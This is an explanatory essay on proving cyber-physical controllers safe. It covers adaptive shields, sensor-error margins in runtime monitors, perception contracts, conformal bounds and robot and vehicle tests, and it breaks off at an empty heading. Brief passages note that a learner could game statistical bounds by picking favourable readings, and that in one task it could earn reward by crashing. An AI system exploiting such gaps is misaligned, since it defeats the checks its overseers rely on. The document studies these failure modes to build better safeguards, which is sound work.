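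The set of candidate models provably shrinks to the accurate model with probability 1 if, in every state, each wrong model has an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes it from the accurate one. This is a strong condition. Even the car doesn't meet it, because a stationary car can't test its brakes.

Without the condition, a learner can use up its actions without identifying the right model. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample in which the controller can act only once, setting a quantity x to either 0 or 1. Afterwards, x changes at a rate of 0, 5 or x, depending on which of three models is right. Suppose the true rate is 0. Setting x to 1 would refute both wrong models, but setting it to 0 refutes only the model with rate 5, because x would also stay at 0 under the model with rate x. A learner that chooses 0 has removed a model, as required, but can never tell the other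 two apart.

### Changing a model together with its proof

Someone has to supply the candidate models and prove each one safe. Fulton and Platzer do this with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and the script that proves it safe, and produce a changed model and a new proof script. One update adds a disturbance to the differential equations, adjusts the controller's guards and repairs the proof. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the controller to keep clear of the entire circle. A third starts without a model and derives linear differential equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data and a safety requirement.

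These computations are slow, so engineers would normally run them before deployment. They can apply every available update to every model several times. The safety theorem then needs only the weaker assumption that some sequence of these updates turns one of the initial models into an accurate one.

The designers could update the corridor robot's model to allow for the box approaching at up to 10 centimetres per second. The guard distance would rise from 5.5 to 7.7 centimetres, so a robot 6 centimetres from the box would have to stop. They would also have to permit contact once the robot has stopped, or let it reverse, as they would for a person in the corridor.

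Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration the controller chose. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps each, JSC crashed 204 times, while model update learning never crashed and earned substantially more reward. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might step into the road. The algorithm restored the full set of models when the car moved on to the pedestrian, because what it had learned about the other car at the intersection did not help there.

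The set of models contained the right one, so the absence of crashes is less informative than the 204 crashes, which show how badly a learner can do when its only model is slightly wrong. The team also ran simplified, discretised models and translated the monitors into Python by hand, so VeriPhy's proofs about the executable did not cover these tests.

### Leaving the number open in the proof

A finite list is a poor way to describe an unknown braking strength, which could be any number in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* leaves the number open. The model contains the true strength b as an unknown symbol, and the controller uses only a lower bound L on it. For the car, the proof then has to establish

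L ≤ b ∧ precondition → [(ctrl using L; plant using b)∗] safe

for all values of L and b. Engineers prove this once, before the car drives. They also have to prove that some action is always available and that a tighter bound never turns a state covered by the proof into one that isn't. For the car this holds because a larger L only shortens the braking distance in the invariant. The car can therefore start with a cautious bound and raise it as it measures its brakes, without any new proof.

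The measurements are noisy, so the car can't set L to the deceleration it observes. Suppose each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that a computed bound is too high. The bound must then be 4.75 standard deviations below the observed value. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the standard deviation to a fifth.

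| Evidence | Lower bound on braking | Room needed to accelerate from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| only the designers' initial bound | 2 m/s² | 35.5 m |
| one reading of 5 | 2.62 m/s² | 28.3 m |
| 25 readings that average 5 | 4.52 m/s² | 18.6 m |
| exact knowledge that b is 5 | 5 m/s² | 17.35 m |

The proof, which contains no probabilities, shows that the car can become unsafe only if one of the bounds is wrong. The statistics limit the chance of a wrong bound and don't involve the car's motion. The designers set a total error budget ε, and each computation of a bound uses up part of it. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it never exceeds ε. The main theorem says that an entire run, however long, is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is used up, the car continues with the last bounds computed. This guarantee is weaker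 than Platzer's, which leaves no chance of failure, but the designers can choose how small to make ε.

This calculation would be wrong if the learner could pick favourable readings. If it made a hundred measurements and used only the highest, a one-in-a-million risk would become almost one in ten thousand. The shield therefore hides the measured values from the program that decides which readings to average. It also forbids reusing a reading in a later control cycle, because the earlier result may have influenced where the machine went next.

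### Unknowns that vary from place to place

The method also handles unknown functions. One of the paper's examples is a train on a track of unknown slope, where f(x) is the extra acceleration that the slope causes at position x. The designers assume that f changes by at most k per metre. A reading ωᵢ taken at position xᵢ then says something about the present position x, though less the further away it was taken. Averaging several readings with weights λᵢ that add up to 1 gives the upper bound

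f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz √(Σ λᵢ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is the number of standard deviations that the accepted error requires, such as the 4.75 above. Putting all the weight on the nearest reading keeps the first term small, while spreading it over many readings reduces the second. On irregular track with an accurate sensor, the train should average a few nearby readings, and on even track with a noisy sensor it should average many. A learning algorithm can make this choice and decide when to spend the error budget, because the bound is sound for any weights chosen without seeing the measurements.

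### What the adaptive shield gained

In four simulated case studies, the paper compares the adaptive shield with a fixed shield, which never updates its bounds, and with no shield. The table gives the reward after training and the unshielded learner's number of crashes during training, both averaged over three runs. The two rows for varied tracks belong to the same case study.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
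|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, even slopes and much noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, during training or afterwards. In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered between about half and nearly all of the reward lost with the fixed shield. The difference was greatest for the robot, which had to cross a river by a bridge whose position it didn't know. It could not learn to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. In the aircraft task, the learner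 didn't know at first whether the other aircraft was following its own collision warnings, and it manoeuvred more gently once it had established that the other aircraft was doing so.

The shield added less than 15 per cent to the training time. The case studies produced 32 formulas to prove, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

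The simulators matched the models, and a real machine would have to satisfy the same assumptions. The equations must have the right form, the noise must be independent between readings and have a known distribution, and any unknown constants must not change. If the car measures its brakes on a dry road and then reaches a patch of ice, its lower bound is wrong, no matter how many readings it is based on. Treating the grip as a function of position doesn't help much, since ice can begin within a few centimetres and k would have to be enormous. The published shield has no plant monitor, so engineers would need to add one to detect such a change.

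### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

AI safety researchers have argued about the same problem on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would need a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. In the logical safety stack, the differential equations are the world model, the formula "safe" is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

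Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The model can include uncertainty about itself. An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would be evidence that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

They illustrate the first reply with a small calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, an error probability of one in a million per decision gives a lower bound of about 96.5 per cent for an hour's drive. That would be far too low for a road vehicle, and someone would still have to justify the one-in-a-million figure.

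Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs are about simplified and uncertain representations, not the world. Drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. The guarantees for the Perseverance Mars lander's software covered only the program, and nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson rejects the idea of proving a failure rate of zero and finds it more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the world model matches the world.

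*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a proof may need only an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, and not a prediction of its exact value. The post also argues that there are options between certainty and rough estimates, since one can prove an upper bound on a probability, as the adaptive shield does. For cases where the model is wrong, the post recommends runtime monitors that switch to a more cautious backup.

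In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of formal verification maintains that the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena are completely known, and that engineers can build their models on them. A critic replies that engineers mostly rely on measurements and local approximations, and overbuild their systems to suppress effects they cannot model well. The critic's description is more useful for the car. The car's proof requires a bound on braking strength, which engineers can only get by measuring, since nobody derives the grip of a tyre on a wet road from particle physics.

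Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but for the car the new problem is easier. Whether the brakes always deliver at least 2 metres per second squared of deceleration is a much narrower question than whether a neural network will ever cause a collision, and engineers can test it on the worst roads they can find. No one can yet write a comparable list of questions for an AI system that deals with people, companies and software all over the world. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to the larger proposal than to a proof about braking.

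Monitors and backups protect less against a wrong physical model than defenders suggest. Stopping is a good backup for a robot whose wheels run slightly too fast, but it doesn't help when a box is moving toward the robot, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

Platzer concedes that only "magic" would help if every assumption were wrong. His argument assumes instead that engineers have many plausible models and that at least one is right. Measurements can rule out wrong models, but they can't show that any of the models is right.

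## How much sensor error can the guarantee tolerate?

Every runtime check in the stack, including those that detect a wrong physical model, uses sensor readings in place of true values. If a reading could be wrong by any amount, it would give no information about where the machine is. Real sensors are usually only slightly wrong, so Platzer's claim of zero control error assumes a bound on their error.

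### A margin on the guard

Suppose the corridor robot's distance readings can be off by up to 3 centimetres. The robot may drive at full speed only if the true distance d is at least 5.5 centimetres, but its program knows only the reading m. Since d could be as small as m − 3, the program has to check that m is at least 8.5. In dL, the model gains a line for the sensor, and the guard tests the reading:

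```
sense  ≡  m := ∗; ?(d − 3 ≤ m ≤ d + 3)
drive  ≡  ?m ≥ εV + 3; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V
```

The rest of the proof hardly changes, because the two lines together imply the old guard, d ≥ εV. But the robot becomes more cautious. If the sensor reads 3 centimetres too low, the robot has to stop while still almost 11.5 centimetres from the wall.

A car must also allow for errors in its measured speed. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 10 metres per second, needed 17.35 metres of room to accelerate. If its speed reading can be half a metre per second too low and its distance reading a metre too high, it needs about 19.7 metres. The speed error accounts for 1.4 metres of the increase, and its share rises with speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

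The guarantee can fail after a single reading outside the bound. Suppose the robot is 4 centimetres from the wall and the sensor reports 10. The controller monitor accepts full speed, and the robot hits the wall 0.16 seconds later, before its next decision. The same 6-centimetre error would do no harm if the robot were 50 centimetres from the wall.

Unlike the car that crashed on the icy road, the robot takes an action that the proof forbids at the robot's true distance. This is a control error even on the narrow reading of Platzer's claim, so the claim needs a condition on the sensors.

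### Errors in the motors

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend ModelPlex to inexact actuators and sensors. For actuators, the model distinguishes the command u from its physical effect ũ, which may differ from u by at most Δ. No sensor measures ũ directly, so the monitor checks whether some permitted value of ũ would explain the other readings:

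⟨ctrl; ũ := any value within Δ of u; plant⟩ ∃ũ⁺ (x = x⁺)

Suppose the robot receives a command to drive at 20 centimetres per second and may go up to 2 centimetres per second faster or slower. In 0.2 seconds it covers between 3.6 and 4.4 centimetres. If it started 50 centimetres from the wall and its distance sensor is exact, the monitor accepts readings from 45.6 to 46.4 centimetres. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the loop invariant still holds after any motion that passes this check, provided the invariant does not contain ũ.

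With a fixed error of 2 centimetres per second, a robot that can't reverse might creep into the wall even when the command is zero. In their aircraft example, Mitsch and Platzer make the disturbance proportional to the command, so there is no disturbance when the command is zero.

### Comparing two inexact readings

Checking the motion is harder when the sensor is inexact too. Suppose the motors are perfect again, the sensor may be off by 3 centimetres, and the first reading is 50. The true distance is then between 47 and 53 centimetres. After the robot has driven 4 centimetres, it is between 43 and 49, so the next reading can be anything from 40 to 52. The monitor accepts this whole range. In general, it checks that

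∃y within Δ of the first reading: ⟨ctrl; plant; sense⟩ ∃y⁺ (x = x⁺)

where y and y⁺ are the true values before and after the motion, and x = x⁺ compares everything the machine can observe. A running program can't search through all real numbers for a suitable y, so KeYmaera X eliminates the "there exists" in advance. For the robot, this leaves a simple check that the second reading is within 6 centimetres of 46.

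The monitor checks only that at least one possible true value fits the model, but the controller has to be safe for all of them. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require proof of a stronger property: if every true value compatible with the current reading satisfies the invariant, then after any run of the model, every true value compatible with the next reading must satisfy it too. If every value compatible with the first reading satisfies the invariant and the sensors stay within their error bounds, the invariant still holds after every motion that passes the monitor.

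This requirement is very strict because the monitor estimates the true distance from the latest reading alone. Suppose the robot has stopped 2 centimetres from the wall and the sensor reads 5, so the true distance is between 2 and 8. If the next reading is 0, the range becomes −3 to 3, which includes impossible positions beyond the wall. The requirement then fails even though the robot has not moved. The 8.5-centimetre guard is safe, but its proof does not satisfy this stronger requirement. A stricter guard would not help, because the robot is already standing still.

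The monitor can also miss gradual changes. In one example, Mitsch and Platzer simulate an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed with an error of up to 0.1. The model assumes that this speed is constant, so two successive readings may differ by up to 0.2. When the true speed drifts, the monitor accepts two more readings and raises the alarm only at the third. In general, after n steps the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). For the robot, that is 66 centimetres after ten cycles (about two seconds).

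### Using the earlier readings

Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a monitor that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true value. After each motion, it shifts both bounds by the distance the model predicts, then keeps only the values that fit the new reading. For the stationary robot, the first reading gives 2 to 8 centimetres and the second gives −3 to 3, so the true distance must be between 2 and 3. The bounds never widen and usually narrow as more readings arrive. The monitor also detects drift sooner, because a slow change eventually leaves no value that fits all the readings.

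The older readings help only if every one of them was within its error bound. Suppose the robot is 9.5 centimetres from the wall and reads 10. It drives for a full cycle at top speed and ends up 4 centimetres away. From the first reading, the monitor predicts a true distance between 1.5 and 7.5 centimetres. The next reading is a faulty 10, which implies a distance between 7 and 13. The ranges overlap between 7 and 7.5, so the monitor accepts the reading and calculates that the robot is at least 7 centimetres from the wall. The robot may then drive at full speed and crash. Only a reading above 10.5 would have triggered an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer assume that such outliers do not occur and rely on sensor fusion, which compares several sensors, to remove them.

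Allowing for uncertainty also makes the monitor formulas longer. The water tank's monitor grew from 19 operators to 30 with actuator errors and to 100 with sensor errors. In simulations with random sensor errors, roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the steps the tank's monitor accepted did not fit the model, and it rejected a similar share of the steps that did fit. For a ground robot that avoids obstacles, the monitor with sensor errors had 10,980 operators, and KeYmaera X and its solvers took about half an hour to check the safety proof and derive the formula. This all happens before the robot moves, but a formula that long is hard for a person to review.

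### The gap in the compiled program

The published VeriPhy proof by Bohrer and colleagues includes none of this, because it treats every sensor reading as exact.

Subtracting the 3 centimetres in the driver code keeps the robot off the wall, but it can cause false alarms in the plant monitor. Suppose the robot is 8.5 centimetres away and the reading is correct. The driver reports 5.5, and the controller monitor allows full speed. After a full cycle, the robot is 3 centimetres away and the sensor reads 2, so the driver reports −1. The plant monitor's check fails and the sandbox hands over to unverified code, although nothing has gone wrong. To rule out these false alarms, the robot would have to stop whenever the raw reading was below 14.5 centimetres.

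### A logic with beliefs

In the dL model of the inexact sensor, m is an ordinary variable, and only the modeller's care prevents the controller from using the true distance d. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019) make the distinction between belief and truth part of the logic. Their d4L extends dL with modalities for the controller's beliefs and an operator that changes those beliefs as the controller observes and reasons. A guard can then require the robot to believe that the wall is at least 5.5 centimetres away. Martins and colleagues give sound proof rules and use them to prove a simplified aircraft controller safe.

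Beliefs can be false, so a safety proof in d4L still needs an assumption about how the controller's observations relate to the world. For a laser sensor, engineers can base this assumption on measurements. The assumption is much harder to justify when a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image.

### Safe learning from images

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, by Nathan Hunt and colleagues, presents VSRL, which connects a vision network to monitors derived from dL proofs. An object detector locates safety-relevant objects, and a controller monitor uses their positions to check each proposed action. If the monitor rejects the action, the program picks a safe one at random. Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement because, if the program always replaced an unsafe action with the same safe one, the learner could not tell the two apart and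 would have no reason to avoid the unsafe one.

The learner receives the whole image, so it can earn rewards from objects that the detector does not recognise. The developers need to train the detector only on hazards and the machine itself. They trained it on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background at various positions and angles.

The team tested VSRL in four simulated environments. In XO, the learner collects Xs and avoids Os. The other three are cruise control, steering past obstacles to a goal, and a clean-up task in which the learner collects "pointmesses" before reaching a goal. In the clean-up task, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates more pointmesses, so a learner can earn reward by crashing. The table compares VSRL with PPO, the standard learning algorithm it builds on, and gives medians over at least four training runs.

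| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Steering to a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean-up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL took no unsafe actions and lost almost no reward, and in cruise control it earned far more reward than PPO. Both methods did poorly at the last two tasks, so those results are weak evidence of how much the filter reduces a capable learner's reward. Hunt and colleagues also prove that if the underlying algorithm converges to an optimal policy, adding the filter makes it converge to the best safe policy.

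The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position. Engineers have to build this error into the dL model. In the paper's example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the guard adds a margin to the one used for a car without a disturbance. If the positions of the car and the obstacle can each be off by half a metre, the distance between them can be off by a metre, so the car needs 18.35 metres of clearance before it may accelerate, instead of 17.35.

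Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is plausible for their test environments, where the same few objects always appear at the same size, but they do not report a value for ε or a measured error for the detector. On a real road, a detector may miss a vehicle entirely, and adding a distance margin of any size would not account for that error.

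### Perception contracts

Some researchers try to derive the bound instead of assuming it. A perception contract describes which outputs a vision network may produce in each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M by two conditions, for every state x in an invariant set R and every environment e in a chosen range:

```
conformance:   h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
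correctness:   f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R
```

Here h is the vision network, g the controller and f the motion. Conformance means the network's output is always among those the contract allows. Correctness means every allowed output leads to an action that keeps the machine in R. For the corridor robot, M(d) would contain all readings from d − 3 to d + 3, but a contract can allow larger errors for distant objects or particular positions.

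Correctness concerns only the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it much as they would prove a dL model safe. Conformance concerns the network and everything that affects the image, and researchers check it on data. The proof therefore assumes the error bound, and the evidence for that bound is empirical.

At runtime, the car has the network's output and must find the set of true states that could have produced it. Miao and colleagues learn this set from data with a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of estimates instead of a single one. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the true one. For the corridor robot, a reading of 8.5 would give a range of 5.5 to 11.5, and the controller would use 5.5.

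Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that use two vision networks, YOLO to detect other vehicles and LaneNet to detect lanes, in various kinds of weather. They chose 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated safety, so the results don't measure the car's overall safety rate. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45, or 73 per cent, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. Safety still depended on conformance, and they attribute the other 12 failures to learned sets that did not always contain the true state.

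*VISION-SLS* (2026) also calibrates its error bound from data, and plans the motion and the controller together. It gives hard safety guarantees as long as the bound covers the error. On a small-scale racing car task, it achieved 100 per cent safety, compared with 93 per cent reported for an earlier method. The car used laser readings, so the result is weak evidence about bounds for cameras.

### From zero to zero with a stated probability

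Conformal prediction is a general method for attaching a probability to a bound of this kind, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to safety shields. In the simplest form of the method, engineers take n images for which they know the true distance and record the network's error on each. If the next image comes from the same source, the network's error on it will be no greater than the largest recorded error with probability at least n/(n + 1). With 999 images, that is 99.9 per cent. The engineers do not need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

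A bound that holds 99.9 per cent of the time is weak for a machine that takes many readings. A robot with a cycle of 0.22 seconds takes about 16,400 readings an hour, so around 16 of them could be outside the bound. The dL proof shows that the robot executes no unsafe action as long as every reading is within the bound. If each reading is outside it with probability at most δ, then over n readings

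P(no unsafe action) ≥ 1 − nδ

This changes the guarantee from "provably zero" to "zero with a stated probability". The proof still excludes every control error while the bound holds, but the bound is statistical and may fail. With δ at one in a million, which would take 999,999 calibration images, the chance of at least one bad reading in an hour could still be 1.6 per cent. Reducing that chance to one in a million per hour by this method would take more than 16 billion images.

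The true risk of an unsafe action is probably much lower, because most bad readings occur far from an obstacle or make it seem closer than it is. Engineers could therefore calibrate only for errors that make the robot overestimate its distance from an obstacle. But they would then have to collect enough images from the rare situations where such an error matters.

The probability is also an average over all the calibration conditions, so it can be high even if the bound always fails in the conditions where the margin matters most. Suppose one image in a thousand shows fog, and the network's error exceeds the bound in all of those images and no others. The bound then holds for 99.9 per cent of images but fails throughout a drive in fog.

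If the car moves somewhere much foggier, even the average no longer applies, because the new images come from a different distribution than the calibration images. This problem, called distribution shift, affects the approaches differently.

| Approach | Basis for the error bound | Effect of distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors by Mitsch and Platzer | supplied by the engineers | none while errors stay within the bound, otherwise no guarantee |
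| VSRL | assumed for the object detector | the same |
| Perception contracts | checked on data for a chosen range of environments | no guarantee outside that range unless the network still conforms |
| *VISION-SLS* | calibrated from data | the bound may become too small, and the guarantee then lapses |
| Conformal prediction | statistical, with a stated probability | the stated probability no longer applies |

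None of these approaches proves that a vision network's error stays below a given number of metres on real roads. Such a proof would have to relate the network's output to true distances, which would require a model of how roads, vehicles and weather produce images. A proof about the network alone could show that small changes in the pixels cause only small changes in the output, but the output could still be wrong.

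*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the change of environment. It models the vision system and the machine together, giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of one exact value. Researchers verify that this model is safe, then validate it in the environment where the machine will operate. They can then find out whether the probabilities still fit before relying on the old guarantee, but they need new data from each environment.

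## What have the robot and vehicle experiments shown?

The proofs assume bounds for a machine's brakes, motors and sensors, and engineers have to measure the real machine to justify them. Experiments can also show how often the machine violates the model's assumptions, how often the monitors interrupt it, and whether it still does its job. They add nothing to the theorem about the envelope, which already covers every run of the model.

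A plant monitor compares the motion with the model in every control cycle, so it gives evidence about the model's assumptions much sooner than a count of rare crashes. But an hour of testing on a dry floor doesn't show whether those assumptions hold on a wet one.

Besides the cruise-control and highway simulations described earlier, researchers have tested monitors based on dL proofs on various vehicles. The table compares five of these studies.

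| Vehicle | Where it drove | Controller | Did the monitor override it? | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot, 2018 | real robot and simulation | two simple programs | yes | not given |
| Car following waypoints, 2019 | simulator | conventional, with human drivers for comparison | yes | not given |
| Army off-road vehicle, 2021 | two simulators and the real vehicle | neural network | only in the simpler simulator | not given |
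| Racing car, 2022 | simulator | neural network | only if a second check also failed | not given |
| Autoware, 2026 | two simulators | conventional | no, it checked recordings | 163 routes in each simulator |

### The corridor robot on real hardware

Bohrer and colleagues ran the compiled sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at a set speed of 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. One controller kept to the set speed while that was safe and otherwise stopped, so the monitor had nothing to reject. The other was deliberately faulty and commanded full speed near the obstacle.

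The fallback took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. It therefore rolled about 2 centimetres after the command to stop, within the 2.5-centimetre stopping margin the team had measured. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle came closer, the robot stopped before reaching it.

The robot's laser sensor can be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, which is more than the gap that remained. It also detects only about 94 per cent of obstacles over its typical indoor range of two metres. If it missed an obstacle at close range, the controller monitor would accept full speed. The compiled program's theorem assumes exact readings, so the good results depended partly on the sensor working well in those runs. Bohrer and colleagues write that the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms, but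 they give no rate and do not compare the robot's progress with and without the sandbox.

The experiments tested hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances only in simulation, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the results. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe after the plant monitor failed, but according to the graph's caption, the environment caused a collision in the runs with plant violations. The caption is more plausible, at least for the hostile obstacle, because a robot that can only stop cannot escape an obstacle that keeps moving towards it.

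### A model that can steer

The paper that Platzer cites as his demonstration uses a more realistic vehicle. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, model a car that accelerates and steers along a route made of straight lines and circular arcs. The car is always at the origin of the coordinates, so the next waypoint (x, y) moves towards it:

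x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0

Here x points forward and y to the left, v is the speed, a is the acceleration, and T is the longest time between decisions. The curvature k is one divided by the radius of the arc. On a straight road k is 0, so x decreases at rate v while y stays the same.

No car follows an arc exactly, so the model allows a band around it:

|k|ε ≤ 1 ∧ |k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

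On a straight road, the second condition reduces to |y| < ε, which means the waypoint lies less than ε to the left or right of the car's line of travel.

Each waypoint also has a speed range, from vₗ to vₕ, which the car must respect when it arrives. It may drive faster before then if it has enough room to slow down. Unless its speed is at most vₕ and would still be so after the next cycle, the controller monitor requires

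(1 + |k|ε)² · (vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vₕ²)/(2B)) + ε ≤ max(|x|, |y|)

This is the braking guard from the earlier car example, except that the car must slow to vₕ instead of stopping. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and makes a decision every half second. It must reach the waypoint at no more than 6 metres per second, and ε is 1 metre. On a straight road, it may accelerate when the waypoint is at least 14.75 metres ahead. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, the distance rises to about 16.2 metres, because the car might take the shorter path along the inside of the band. A similar condition ensures the car has room to speed up to vₗ.

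The safety theorem establishes that the car's speed is in the required range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness theorem establishes that while the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations can take it there at the right speed. Neither theorem covers obstacles, so the route planner has to choose waypoints that avoid them.

For the safety proof, the team guided KeYmaera X through 279 interactions, the prover completed 53,883 steps automatically, and the finished proof script runs in 23 seconds. For the liveness proof, the figures are 589 interactions, 225,607 automatic steps and 73 seconds. Both proofs hold for any values of ε, T, A and B that meet the assumptions, so engineers can adapt the monitor to another vehicle without a new proof.

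### A simulated car that left the model

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own, more detailed physics. A bang-bang controller switched between steering hard left and hard right. A gentler PD controller steered according to how far the car was from its intended position and direction. The team ran the PD controller with three settings. Amateur human drivers also drove the car for comparison. The table gives the average speed and the rate at which the plant monitor failed, with ε set to 1 metre.

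| Track | Bang-bang | PD, slowest setting | PD, fastest setting | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 6.3 m/s, 8.2% | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 9.9 m/s, 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 3.8 m/s, 18.6% | 4.0 m/s, 4.0% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 9.7 m/s, 21.1% |
| Clover with long, fast curves | did not finish | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

The controller monitor rejected far fewer actions, at most 4.7 per cent on any track and about 0.2 per cent on the clover. The controller's decisions on the clover would have suited a car that obeyed the equations, but two thirds of the plant checks there failed, so the low rejection rate gives little assurance of safety.

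Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations, "as promised". But the theorem guarantees this only while the plant monitor passes, so on the clover the guarantee covered about a third of the PD controllers' driving. They attribute many of the monitor failures there to tracking error, meaning the car strayed from its path. Since they define safe driving as staying within a tolerance of the path, "no safety violations" probably refers to something narrower, such as the theorem's condition on speed. It is also hard to see how the car averaged 29.5 metres per second, or 106 kilometres per hour, if the sandbox braked every time the plant monitor failed.

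Faster driving broke the model's assumptions more often on the first two tracks, and careful tuning helped. The paper does not report how the same controllers drove without the monitor, so we can't tell how much the monitor slowed them. The proofs also assume perfect sensing, and AirSim did not explicitly simulate sensor errors.

The one source Platzer cites for a small-scale demonstration describes a simulation. Bohrer and colleagues described tests on a physical vehicle as work in progress. At that time, the physical evidence for the full stack came from the corridor robot, which drove in a straight line at no more than 25 centimetres per second.

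### A network on an army vehicle

Neither of those studies used a learned controller. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle used by the US Army, and described it in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (2021). The network's waypoints each specify a position, a direction of travel and a speed limit.

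Two points represent the vehicle, one to its left and one to its right, each the minimum turning radius away. The vehicle has reached a waypoint when both points are within 2ε of their targets, so a single test covers position and direction. With a turning radius of 5 metres and ε of 0.17 metres, a vehicle exactly at the waypoint may be pointing up to about 3.9 degrees away from the required direction. The training reward used the same distances, so the network was trained on the same definition of the task as the proof uses.

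Kopylov and colleagues proved that every permitted action keeps the vehicle in a safe region, and that at every point in that region, some action is permitted until the vehicle arrives. The second theorem guarantees only that some steering command is safe for some length of time, which could be shorter than a real control cycle. The proof took several person-months and was at least four times as large as the 2019 waypoint proof.

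In a simple simulator, the network reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. It had trouble on the real vehicle because the controls responded less quickly and accurately than in simulation. The team retrained it in a more detailed simulator calibrated to the MRZR. The Army's evaluators then found that it kept closer to the planned path than the existing controller and was reliably faster, but that it sometimes accelerated too aggressively and did not feel under enough control at high speed. The paper gives no measurements to support these impressions.

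The monitor worked in the simple simulator but was not yet usable on the real vehicle, because its model assumes that steering takes effect instantly. The real drives therefore provide evidence only about the network. They also show that a correct proof can be useless for a particular vehicle if the proof's model is too simple.

Testing also improved the formal work. The first definition of a feasible waypoint excluded too many of the waypoints the route planner produced, so Kopylov and colleagues relaxed it and proved the new version safe. The original proof could not have revealed this problem, since an overly strict definition is just as safe.

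### Alarms on a racetrack

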